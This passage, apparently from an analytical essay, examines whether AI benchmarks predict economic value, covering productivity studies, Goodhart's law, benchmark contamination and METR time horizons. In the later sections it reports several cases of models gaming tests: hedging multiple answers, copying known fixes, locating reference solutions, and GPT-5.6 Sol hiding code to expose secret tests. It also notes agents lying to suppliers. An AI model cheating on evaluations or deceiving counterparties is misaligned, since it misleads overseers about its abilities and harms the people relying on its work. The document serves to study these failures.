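With *k* = 2.8 and *S* = 1.3, *f* is about 0.36. If coding took 36% of the time needed for a release, making coding 2.8 times faster would make releases 1.3 times faster.

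Further gains in coding speed would then add little to the overall speed-up. Doubling coding speed, to 5.6 times the original, would raise the overall speed-up only from 1.3 to about 1.4, and even instant coding would raise it only to 1.56. Doubling the speed of the other stages instead, such as testing and review, would raise it to about 2.2. An employer can learn something about *k* from a coding benchmark, but the employer's output depends on *S*.

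The 36% is an illustration, since nobody measured how the developers divided their time. The 2.8 includes commits by autonomous agents, but the 1.3 excludes any effect they had on releases. Without the agents' commits, the rise was about 2.45-fold, and *f* would be 39%. If we keep the 2.8 but assume the extra code made the other stages take 10% longer, *f* would be about 45%. The calculation also assumes that each commit is as useful as before. If many of the new ones are trivial, useful coding has sped up by less than 2.8 times, and the other stages limit the gain in releases less than they seem to.

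Demirer and colleagues used a more detailed model, in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with new human effort. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between these two inputs, which measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, people need both in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Above one, they can largely make do with either. A value of 0.25 means that more code is a poor replacement for human review and testing. They call the model highly stylized and the estimate suggestive.

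More releases don't necessarily bring more users, either. Developers added roughly 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month to Apple's App Store from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not rise, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. In Google's Android store, total downloads of new apps were also flat, and downloads of new extensions for Google's Chrome browser fell.

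The extra apps may be bad, or people, who have limited time, may not have found the good ones yet. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right. App stores also don't include software that companies write for their own use, where AI may be creating value that download figures don't measure.

### From output to profit

Many companies do seem to be writing such software. The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 32% of respondents' organizations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with AI.

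About 80% of survey respondents who use AI in their jobs said it had improved their productivity. But only 37% of respondents said AI had added anything to their organization's earnings before interest and taxes, a common measure of profit. That share was about the same a year earlier, although the share of organizations using AI on a large scale had risen from 38% to 44% and the models had improved a lot.

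The 37% figure is crude because a company counts the same whether AI added $1,000 or $1 billion to its profit, so profits from AI could have grown without changing the share. But the share of respondents who credited AI with at least 5% of EBIT and called its effect significant also stayed at about 6%. All these answers depend on respondents' opinions about what profit would have been without AI. The developers in METR's study misjudged how AI affected their own work, and it is harder for a manager to judge its effect on a whole company.

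Profit can also stay flat while AI creates a lot of value, if competition forces companies to pass the savings on to customers. Unchanged EBIT is therefore better evidence about earned money than about created value.

Forecasters sometimes look at AI developers' revenue instead, since customers who keep paying presumably get value from the product. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses revenue as one of three ways to predict when AI will be able to automate coding. The others are uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up coding, and the length of tasks a model can complete. The group gives uplift the most weight, partly because it is unclear how much revenue an AI that could automate coding would bring in. Revenue is also a less direct measure of coding ability than task length.

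Revenue and test scores can correlate strongly just because both rise every year. The best score on Epoch AI's index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If a developer's revenue tripled every year over the same period, each extra point would correspond to about 8% more revenue. The correlation would be almost perfect, but time could be the shared cause, as in the earlier example of a developer that cut its prices every year.

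Departures from the trend are more informative, so an evaluator could check whether revenue grows unusually fast after an unusually large rise in the index. Another test could use reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and first arrived in September 2024. Epoch AI finds that models without this ability have improved by only 6 points a year. If higher scores bring in revenue, developers who offered reasoning models early should have grown faster than those who didn't. Even if they did, that wouldn't show that their customers profited.

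### Poor tests or slow adoption?

Scores have risen quickly, while the profits that companies credit to AI have barely moved. The tests may be poor proxies that measure abilities businesses don't much need. Or they may accurately measure what the models can do, and businesses need more time to make use of it.

Those who believe in slow adoption can point to computers. He and colleagues note that heavy investment in them from the 1970s to the 1990s raised productivity only where firms also reorganized work and taught new skills. In Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer similarly recommends that companies using AI adopt smaller teams and put more resources into the last stages of software development. If adoption is the obstacle, companies that make such changes should gain more from the same model. Consistent with this, McKinsey finds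 that the 6% of organizations with the largest gains stand out for redesigning their work around AI. But well-managed companies may be better at both redesigning work and making money.

The two large studies of programmers disagree about how much experience with AI matters. He et al. found that the gain from AI grew from 1.5 times after three months of use to almost 2 times after nine. But the models also improved during those months, and the researchers couldn't separate the two effects. When they tested a made-up release date in a month without a new model, it seemed to have as much effect as the real ones.

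Demirer and colleagues studied people who adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. Their gain leveled off, then rose sharply when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Early users of autocomplete in 2022, whose model didn't change, showed no such rise as they gained experience. This suggests that programmers benefit fairly quickly from better models. If so, any long delay in economic results must come from how companies organize the rest of the work, not from individuals learning to use the tools.

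Merali's experiments also suggest that the tests measure something useful, because participants worked faster with newer models even though they had no chance to reorganize anything. But poor coverage explains the small gains in old code and in tasks that require tools better than delay does. The flat figures for app use and profit fit both explanations.

Waiting won't settle the question by itself. Suppose two models score 50 and 70 on a proxy, and companies use one or the other for two years. These invented figures show how much each model might raise profit:

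| Explanation | Time since adoption | Model scoring 50 | Model scoring 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow adoption | 3 months | 2% | 3% |
| Slow adoption | 2 years | 10% | 20% |
| Poor test | 3 months | 2% | 2% |
| Poor test | 2 years | 10% | 10% |

Profits grow over time under both explanations because companies learn to use whatever model they have, so a boom in AI profits would not prove that the tests were right. Better evidence would be the higher-scoring model becoming more profitable than lower-scoring ones once companies know how to use it. The score would then be useful for forecasting, though it could still fail Prentice's criterion, which requires models with equal scores to bring equal profits.

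Existing records could provide weaker evidence sooner. OpenAI could repeat its comparison of departments after a year, with more departments. If GPT-5.6's score gains predict later use better than they predicted immediate use, that would point to slow adoption. Researchers could also look at where economic gains are missing. If they are missing mainly in companies that haven't changed how they work, delay is the likelier cause. If they are missing mainly in the kinds of work that the tests leave out, even in companies that have reorganized, the problem is with the tests.

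The cleanest evidence would come from companies that randomly assign teams to the old or the new model and keep them there for two years. Few companies are likely to agree, because one that believes its new model is better would expect to lose money on every team that keeps the old one. METR has also found that many developers won't give up AI for half their tasks, even when paid $50 an hour.

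## What happens to a proxy once developers train against it?

A proxy that has predicted economic results well can stop doing so once AI developers use its score as a goal. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern tends to collapse when people try to use it to control something. This observation is known as Goodhart's law, and people often shorten it to "a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this happens: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

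### Four mechanisms

The regressional mechanism requires only that the score contains some noise. The model at the top of a leaderboard is probably good, but it probably also had some luck, and an employer who picks it selects for both. Suppose that scores and business outcomes both follow bell curves and correlate at 0.6. If we measure each in standard deviations above average, then:

expected outcome = correlation × score

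If the correlation between score and outcome is 0.6, a model that scores two standard deviations above average has an expected outcome 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 standard deviations above average. The standard deviation around that expected outcome is √(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8, so the model has only about a 16% chance of an outcome at least two standard deviations above average. The score is even less useful for choosing among the leading models, because the correlation falls to about 0.41 within the top half by score.

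*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because an evaluator who knows the correlation can discount the score, as we just did. If the errors are bell-shaped, a higher score still means a better expected outcome. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that this relationship can reverse when huge errors are more common than huge successes. In a simulated business, for example, a skilled agent might triple its money, while a rare bug credits an agent with $1 million. Agents that found the bug would then fill the top of the leaderboard, where a higher score may even go with worse management.

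In the extremal mechanism, the relationship between a proxy and its target holds for ordinary scores but breaks down at very high ones. A higher balance among the early models on Vending-Bench mostly meant that the agent had kept track of its business. But some of the extra money that today's leaders make may come from lying to suppliers, which could later cost a real owner money.

The causal mechanism arises when a developer changes something that accompanies good work but doesn't produce it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, but rewarding length produces longer answers that are no better. Formatting could play the same role in GDPval. A careful accountant's report is usually both tidy and correct, but training a model to write tidy reports may not correct its mistakes.

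In the adversarial mechanism, someone with other goals exploits the measure. In July 2026 Mercor discovered that models were raising their scores on APEX-Agents, its test of professional work, by giving several answers to questions with only one right answer. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, call this "scattergunning". It worked because the test's AI judge checked only whether the right answer appeared somewhere in the response. If a valuation depends on four choices with two plausible options each, a model that guesses gets all four right one time in sixteen, while a model that lists both options every time always passes, even though a client could do little with its report. Developers need not have planned this, since any training that rewards rubric points will favor hedging.

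### Scores since launch

Scores on GDPval and APEX-Agents have risen quickly. The February figures below come from Brand and Burnham, and the April one comes from Mint's *ChatGPT GPT-5.5 vs Claude Opus 4.7 vs Gemini 3.1 Pro*. The September and October scores come from Bennett and colleagues, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* and Mercor's *APEX newsletter*.

| Test | Date | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
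| GDPval | September 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% |
| GDPval | February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 74% |
| GDPval | April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| APEX-Agents | February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 30% |
| APEX-Agents 1.1 | Early September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% |
| APEX-Agents 1.1 | Late September 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 75.5% |
| APEX-Agents 1.1 | October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 82.4% |

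GDPval may be close to saturation, the point at which top scores are so near the maximum that a test no longer separates models. The maximum is unknown, but even a perfect model might not reach 100%, because some of the professionals' work leaves little room for improvement and expert graders often disagree. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 82.3%, slightly less than GPT-5.5.

The APEX-Agents figures reflect both better models and an easier test. For version 1.1, Mercor cut the number of tasks from 480 to 240 and added missing information to the files, and scores rose overall. Fable 5.1's results give a rough idea of the size of the increase. According to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, which still describes the 480-task version, the model scored 55.7% in banking and 65.4% in consulting. It was not among the top three in law, where third place scored 66.5%. Its average across the three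 fields was therefore at most 62.5%, at least six points below its 68.6% on version 1.1. The real difference may be larger, because the older figures may include partial credit for unfinished tasks.

### General skill or fit to the format?

A model can also score higher on APEX-Agents by learning how the tasks are set up. In version 1.1, Mercor put some details needed for the tasks, such as a firm's calculation conventions, in the simulated office's e-mails and documents. Bennett and colleagues found that Gemini 3.8 Flash searched these messages in 93.1% of its runs, while Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only about 15%. When Kimi K3 did search, its success rate rose by 29.7%. A developer could raise a model's score a lot by training it to check the mail first, without teaching it anything about banking. This habit would help only at companies that write their conventions down.

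An evaluator can separate general skill from fit to the published tasks by writing new tasks in the same way and comparing gains on the two sets. Suppose an old model scores 50% on the published tasks and 45% on the new ones, while its successor scores 70% and 55%. The successor gained 20 points on the published tasks but only 10 on the new ones, so about half of the improvement carried over. Without the old model's scores, the evaluator couldn't tell whether the successor did worse on the new tasks because they were unfamiliar or because they were harder.

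Mercor has published part of such a comparison for BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 86.6% on the original and 73.0% on an extended version with tasks by Mercor's experts. GPT-6 Sol fell from 89.4% to 63.2%, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 85.8% to 48.2%. The gap between the highest and lowest of the three scores grew from 3.6 points to 24.8, possibly because familiarity with the original tasks had raised some models' scores more than others'. But harder tasks could also widen the gap between models that had all scored near the top, and Mercor sells new tasks, so it benefits if old ones seem less useful.

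Gains that also appear on other organizations' tests are more likely to reflect general skill. Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* put Gemini 4 Argon first and Sonnet 5.5 second on its own index in October 2026, and Mercor ranked them the same way on APEX-Agents. Their lead is therefore unlikely to come from fitting a single test. It could still come from skill at a common format, since Desai and colleagues found that tests with the same scoring format tend to rank models alike.

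A sudden jump on one test suggests that the model is exploiting a flaw in the test. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a training run in which the company's Laguna M.1 model gained 20% over a weekend on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, without similar gains elsewhere. The model had found the reference solutions in files supplied with the tasks.

### How two programming tests failed

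OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 programming problems and keeping 500. By February 2026 progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a review of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the tests accepted only one particular solution, for example by requiring a function name that wasn't in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

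The 82 flawed problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. If no model could solve them fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, only a little above what models had already reached.

The models had also seen some of the answers during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, the tests required a feature that the description didn't, and the model's reasoning included the software version that had introduced it. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the top score had gained in six months, though earlier models may have solved some of them too. The two faults made each other worse, because a model that has memorized the original fix passes even a test that rejects every other correct fix. This is an example of the extremal mechanism, since score gains came mostly from better programming at lower scores, but near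 the top they came increasingly from having seen the answers.

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. According to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), Scale AI had released this harder test with 731 public tasks in four programming languages, and CAIS adopted it for its dashboard. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

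Later in 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit in which an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken. By that estimate, sound tasks could account for at most 70 points of the best model's 80.3% score, so at least ten points came from broken tasks. Some broken tasks had weak tests that let incomplete fixes pass.

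Others had noticed problems earlier. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates from an audit of the whole set that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain measured the copying for Cursor, which makes a code editor and its own AI models. An AI auditor read the records of Claude Opus 4.8's attempts at SWE-bench Pro and concluded that the model had looked up the known fix in 63% of its successes. Its score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% without access to the web and the project history. The 63% figure therefore overstates how much the score depended on copying. The model had looked up the fix for about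 55% of all the problems but lost only 14 points when it couldn't look fixes up, so it could apparently have solved about three-quarters of those problems anyway.

In Jain's figures for a related test, SWE-bench Multilingual, the score rose by 14.8 points from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 when the models could look up the fix, but by only 6.0 points when they could not. About 40% of the gain therefore remained without that access. Opus 4.6 had scored almost the same in both settings, so the test became less trustworthy as models improved.

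### Who gains from a benchmark?

Some of the companies that build benchmarks also sell training material. Mercor offers developers more than 50,000 tasks written by the same network of experts that writes its benchmarks, and on its newsletter page it invites them to buy training data from "the team behind APEX". A developer who trains on such tasks can learn the experts' style, and what their rubrics reward, without seeing a test question. This isn't cheating, and it may make the model better at real banking, but an outsider can't tell from a leaderboard how much this training raised a model's score. Mercor can profit from low scores, because they suggest that developers need more data, and from rising scores, because they suggest that the data works.

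The overlap is hard to avoid because good tests and good training tasks require the same experts. SemiAnalysis also relied on specialist data companies to build GDPx.

AI developers have a different conflict of interest. OpenAI designed GDPval, SWE-Lancer and SWE-bench Verified, and it decides which scores to publish when it announces a model. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests a possible strategic motive for declaring a test contaminated, since contamination can inflate rivals' scores, especially those of open-source models. But the evidence doesn't show crude favoritism. A competitor's model ranked first when OpenAI launched GDPval, and OpenAI found that its own GPT-5.2 was among the models that reproduced memorized answers.

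### Weighting tasks by how developers respond

Most benchmarks count every task equally, so a developer gains as much from improving a trivial task as from improving a valuable one. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, work out what weights a designer should choose instead. In their model, the designer announces the weights and a developer then decides where to spend its training effort. For a single task, the best weight is:

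weight = value × improvability / (improvability + risk aversion × noise)

Value is what society gains from a one-point improvement. Improvability is how far the score rises in response to a given reward. Noise is how much results vary by chance, such as from one training run to the next, and risk aversion is how much the developer dislikes that variation. Take a task with a value of 10 and an improvability of 4. If risk aversion times noise is 1, the task's weight should be 8. If that product is 12, the weight should be 2.5, because a developer needs a large reward to pursue such an unpredictable result, and the designer counts that risk as a loss. Without noise, the weight would equal the value, however hard the task was to improve.

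Haupt and colleagues then examined a collection of multiple-choice tests. For half the questions, the cheapest way to improve was to train on example answers, at a median cost of $8,500. For 14%, it was to train on more general text, at a median cost of $250,000. Weighting all questions equally would therefore draw developers towards those where training on example answers improves performance. The questions also had little to do with work that people want AI to do. Only 6% of the links between questions and work activities were to activities where workers welcomed both automation and assistance.

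These estimates come from models far smaller than today's leading ones, and the measure of value counts only workers' preferences. The theory also assumes that every gain on a task is real, so it helps a designer who worries that developers will train the wrong skills but doesn't cover models that score well by finding the answers instead of doing the task.

### When training toward a proxy helps

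Training against a proxy can still be useful, even when the score then overstates the gain in profit. Suppose that each point a model gains through real skill raises a company's yearly profit by $1,000, while points gained by fitting the test's format add nothing. If the score rises by 20 points and half of the rise comes from skill, yearly profit rises by $10,000. An analyst who assumed that every point still added $1,000 would have forecast $20,000, twice the actual gain.

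Training does harm when the tricks that raise the score hurt real work, or when the training diverts effort from something more valuable. If each point of fit in the example costs the company $1,500, perhaps because clients receive hedged reports, the same 20-point rise lowers profit by $5,000.

Training toward a proxy is most likely to help when the easiest way to raise the score is to learn to do the work. The proxy's tasks also need to cover the skills that matter most to the employer, and training on them must not make the model worse at other skills.

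Mercor's new version of APEX-Agents gives some reason for optimism. Its system prompt includes an instruction to commit to one answer, and the judge gives hedged answers no credit. Some older models still lost more than 20% to this rule, but most of the newest models lost nothing. Developers may have trained them to be more decisive, which clients would appreciate, or the models may be better at following the instruction. If they are only following the instruction better, an employer who leaves it out would still get hedged reports.

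### Defenses and their costs

Keeping tasks private prevents models from memorizing the answers. By Brand and Burnham's count, the Remote Labor Index keeps 230 of its 240 projects private and GDPval keeps 1,100 of its 1,320 tasks private, while all 480 original APEX-Agents tasks were public. However, OpenAI's launch results for GDPval came from the 220 tasks that are now public. Privacy doesn't stop a developer from training on similar tasks, and it makes errors harder to find. Outsiders could audit SWE-bench Pro because most of what they needed was public.

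Fresh tasks prevent both memorizing and looking up answers, as long as evaluators use them before the answers spread. But they are expensive; Wan and colleagues estimate that a set like GDPval's costs more than $500,000. New tasks also differ in difficulty from old ones, so evaluators have to run some older models on them to make the old and new scores comparable.

Changing the format exposes tricks such as scattergunning, but it makes old and new scores hard to compare, so nobody can say exactly how much progress separates 30% from 75.5% on APEX-Agents. Stricter grading also causes new errors. After Mercor changed its judge to detect hedging, the judge wrongly failed 8.0% of correct answers, up from 5.3%. Cutting off the internet stops models from looking up answers, but it also stops ordinary research, which is part of most office jobs. Jain recommends restricting access only when having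 it would change what the score means.

An evaluator can also audit the test itself. Reading the records of a model's work can reveal copying that the final score does not show, and an AI can do much of the reading. Checking whether the tasks are sound takes more labor. OpenAI's audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems required at least 828 reviews by engineers, and its audit of SWE-bench Pro required about 1,430.

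An outcome audit goes further by following some of the work after delivery, for instance to see whether a project merged the code or a client came back. It could detect all four of Manheim and Garrabrant's mechanisms, including cases where the tasks are all sound but succeeding at them no longer brings in money. But the audit has to wait for the outcome, so an evaluator could run it only on a small sample, perhaps once a year.

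Finally, a benchmark's designer can announce in advance the conditions for retiring it. The trigger could be a top score of 85%, a ten-point gap between scores on public and private tasks, or an audit that finds more than 10% of tasks broken. SWE-bench Verified would have met the last condition. Such a rule keeps people from relying on an outdated test and keeps developers from dropping one only when their rivals are ahead. But retiring a test ends a useful record of progress, and any threshold is somewhat arbitrary. In November 2026, seven months after GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval, Kan and colleagues reported that GDPval and its derivatives were still the most popular general-purpose benchmark in model announcements. They called it "woefully inadequate" for judging today's best models, but they were launching a competing benchmark themselves.

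## How does the right proxy depend on the decision it serves?

Whether a proxy is adequate depends on the decision and on which mistakes would do the most harm. A test that no longer separates the best models can still show a small company whether a cheap one is good enough for its reports. A firm that picks the wrong model loses money, so it needs a ranking that holds for its own work. A forecaster can tolerate being wrong about any one model but needs a scale on which progress stays visible for years. A safety evaluator who asks whether an AI could support itself financially can tolerate some false alarms but very few false reassurances.

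### Putting a price on mistakes

Leaderboards usually list accuracy and cost separately, which doesn't help a firm that must choose between a cheap, careless model and an expensive, careful one. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, express everything in dollars. The firm first sets three prices. The price of error is what it would pay to avoid one wrong answer. The price of latency is what it would pay to get an answer one second sooner. The price of abstention is what it would pay to avoid the model declining to answer, since a person then usually has to take over. The expected cost of giving a model one task is:

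cost = *C* + *λ*<sub>L</sub> × *L* + *λ*<sub>E</sub> × *e* + *λ*<sub>A</sub> × *a*

Here *C* is the cost of running the model, *L* the delay in seconds, *e* the probability of an error and *a* the probability that the model declines to answer. The three *λ* terms are the prices the firm puts on delay, errors and declined answers. A firm can use this formula to rank several models, and the break-even rule to decide whether a model is worth trying.

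Suppose two exporters want an AI to fill in customs forms, and the time each model takes doesn't matter. Model A costs $0.10 a form and gets 5% wrong. Model B costs $1.10 and gets 1% wrong. For an exporter of T-shirts, a wrong form costs $5 in phone calls. For an exporter of fresh fish, a wrong form costs $100 on average because some of the fish spoils.

| Choice | Cost per form if an error costs $5 | $25 | $100 |
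|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | $0.35 | $1.35 | $5.10 |
| Model B | $1.15 | $1.35 | $2.10 |
| Model A, with doubtful forms going to a clerk | $0.55 | $0.75 | $1.50 |

The T-shirt exporter should choose A and the fish exporter B, and the ranking changes when an error costs $25. In the last row, a clerk who charges $4 per form and makes no mistakes handles the 10% of forms on which model A has the lowest confidence. If those forms contain four-fifths of A's errors, only 1% of all forms are still wrong, and A is cheaper than B whatever an error costs. This works only if A's confidence is lower on the answers that are likely to be wrong, which accuracy scores don't measure.

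That ability mattered in Zellinger and Thomson's experiments with cascades, in which a small model answers first and passes the question to a larger one when its confidence is low. Once an error cost more than $0.10, the large model alone usually did better. The exception was a cascade that started with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which beat the large model for most combinations of prices, even when an error cost $10,000. Llama did comparatively badly on its own but was good at judging its own answers. It also graded all the answers in the experiment, which may have inflated its results, though Zellinger and Thomson think that effect is small. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (Zellinger, Liu and Thomson, 2025) tested cascades in which the smaller models could also decline questions. Abstentions rose by 4.1% on average, while cost fell by 13.0% and the error rate by 5.0%. A firm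 would probably welcome that trade if it had an expert on hand to answer the declined questions, but might not otherwise.

Setting the price of error can be the hardest part. For a medical diagnosis, Zellinger and Thomson multiply a malpractice payout of about $500,000 by the chance that a diagnostic error leads to a lawsuit, which their figures put at 1 in 1,500. The resulting $333 is what an error costs the doctor, and the patient may lose far more. A hospital that cares about created value therefore needs a higher price of error than one that cares only about earned money, and the two might choose different models. A rough price is often enough, though, because the same model tends to stay cheapest over a wide range of error prices.

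Zellinger and Thomson compared six models from 2024 and 2025 on 500 of the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. Reasoning models cost 10 to 100 times as much per question as the others but made far fewer mistakes. They were the better choice once an error cost more than $0.01 according to the paper's summary, or $0.20 according to its detailed results. If each minute of delay also cost $5, the threshold rose to about $10. Zellinger and Thomson conclude that a firm automating human work should usually take the most powerful model, because errors cost much more than computing.

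That advice fits GDPval's figures, in which GPT-5's work cost 76 cents and reviewing it cost $86. But the models may have seen the MATH problems in training. Using a single price for all errors could also rank a model with a few ruinous errors above one with many harmless ones. The formula allows a separate price for serious errors, and most firms should probably use one.

The exporters would also need error rates for their own forms, and the cost of an error affects how many forms they have to test. Suppose each exporter tries both models on 200 forms and finds 10 errors by A and 2 by B. The difference is four percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 7.3. The cost per error at which B becomes the better choice is then between $14 and $150. The T-shirt exporter can choose A and stop testing. The fish exporter, whose errors cost $100 each, should lean towards B but would need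 to test more forms to be sure.

### Cost-of-pass

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, propose a measure that doesn't require a price of error. If one attempt costs *C* and succeeds with probability *R*, and attempts are independent, the first success takes 1/*R* attempts on average. The expected cost of a correct answer is therefore:

cost-of-pass = *C* / *R*

For the customs forms, cost-of-pass is $0.10 / 0.95, or about $0.11, for model A and $1.10 / 0.99, or about $1.11, for model B. It favors A by a factor of about ten for both exporters because it includes the cost of producing a right answer but not the damage from wrong ones. It suits work in which anyone can spot a wrong answer at once and discard it, such as a puzzle with a checkable solution. It doesn't suit the fish exporter's forms, because the exporter learns of an error only when the fish is already at the border.

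Erol and colleagues also consider hiring a human expert, and for each problem they take whichever is cheaper, the model or the expert. On AIME, a hard American mathematics contest, the expected cost per correct answer was $15.33 when the choice was between an expert and the small model Llama-3.1-8B, and $2.03 when it was between an expert and OpenAI's o3-mini. Between May 2024 and February 2025, the lowest cost for such difficult problems halved every few months.

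Zellinger and Thomson object that a model is less likely to succeed on a second try at a problem it has already failed, a weakness shared by GDPval's estimate for unlimited attempts. The objection applies when someone divides the cost of an attempt by a model's average accuracy. Erol and colleagues instead estimate the success rate for each problem and assign the expert any problem that the model never solves. Suppose an attempt costs $1, the expert costs $20, and a model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. Dividing by average accuracy gives $2 per correct answer. Calculating the cost for each problem gives $1 for one half and $20 for the other, or $10.50 on average. The $10.50 figure still assumes that the firm knows beforehand which problems to send to the expert.

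### A scale for forecasting

Forecasters extrapolate from the slope of a trend line, so the units on the vertical axis matter. Most benchmark scores are percentages of a chosen set of tasks, and a percentage point doesn't represent a fixed amount of progress. Suppose a test has 20 easy tasks, 60 medium ones and 20 hard ones. If a model that could do only the easy tasks learns to do the medium ones, its score rises from 20% to 80%. If the test had 20 medium tasks and 60 hard ones instead, the same progress would raise the score from 20% to 40%. The same model would seem close to the limit of AI progress on the first test and far from it on the second. Such scores can still rank models and record milestones, but extrapolating from them is risky.

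Dollars are a more natural unit, but wages and prices change for reasons unrelated to AI. METR's time horizon avoids prices by measuring tasks by how long they take skilled people. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it is expected to complete with 50% probability. Unlike a percentage score, this scale has no upper limit in principle, because tasks can always be longer.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. For the remaining tasks, it relies on estimates or on times from quality checks. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task, *h* the time horizon and *b* a number for how steeply success falls as tasks get longer,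 one can write the curve as:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>)

When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half. With a horizon of four hours and *b* = 1, the agent would have an 80% chance on a one-hour task and a 20% chance on a 16-hour task.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. Agents are usually several times faster at tasks they can do, so it doesn't mean that an agent works alone for two hours. The chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so an agent with that horizon doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always completed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so an experienced employee would need less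 time.

METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than an agent's time horizon to estimate it. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less. In January, METR (2026) had expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. In May, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Once an agent completes nearly every task, the estimate depends on a few long ones, and one broken task can change it by many hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a member of METR's staff doubted that colleagues could write hard enough software tasks to keep measuring true horizons through the end of 2026.

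METR extended the scale in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now do tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of the open-ended tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The horizon is therefore still growing for work that a computer can check, but this growth doesn't show progress on every kind of work.

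### How cheating changes the estimate

In June 2026, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
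|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these measurements robust. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly, so counting cheating attempts as failures probably underestimates what the model can do. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. Counting them as successes credits the model for finding flaws in the test.

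The decision helps determine which rule to use. An employer would count cheating as failure, because a program that only appears to work is worthless to a customer. A safety evaluator would worry that the model's real ability is close to the top of the range. The choice is hardest for a forecaster, because 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings above 11.3 hours, or more than 16 months of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months. The forecaster should at least use the same rule for every model, but the trend will still bend if models start to cheat more.

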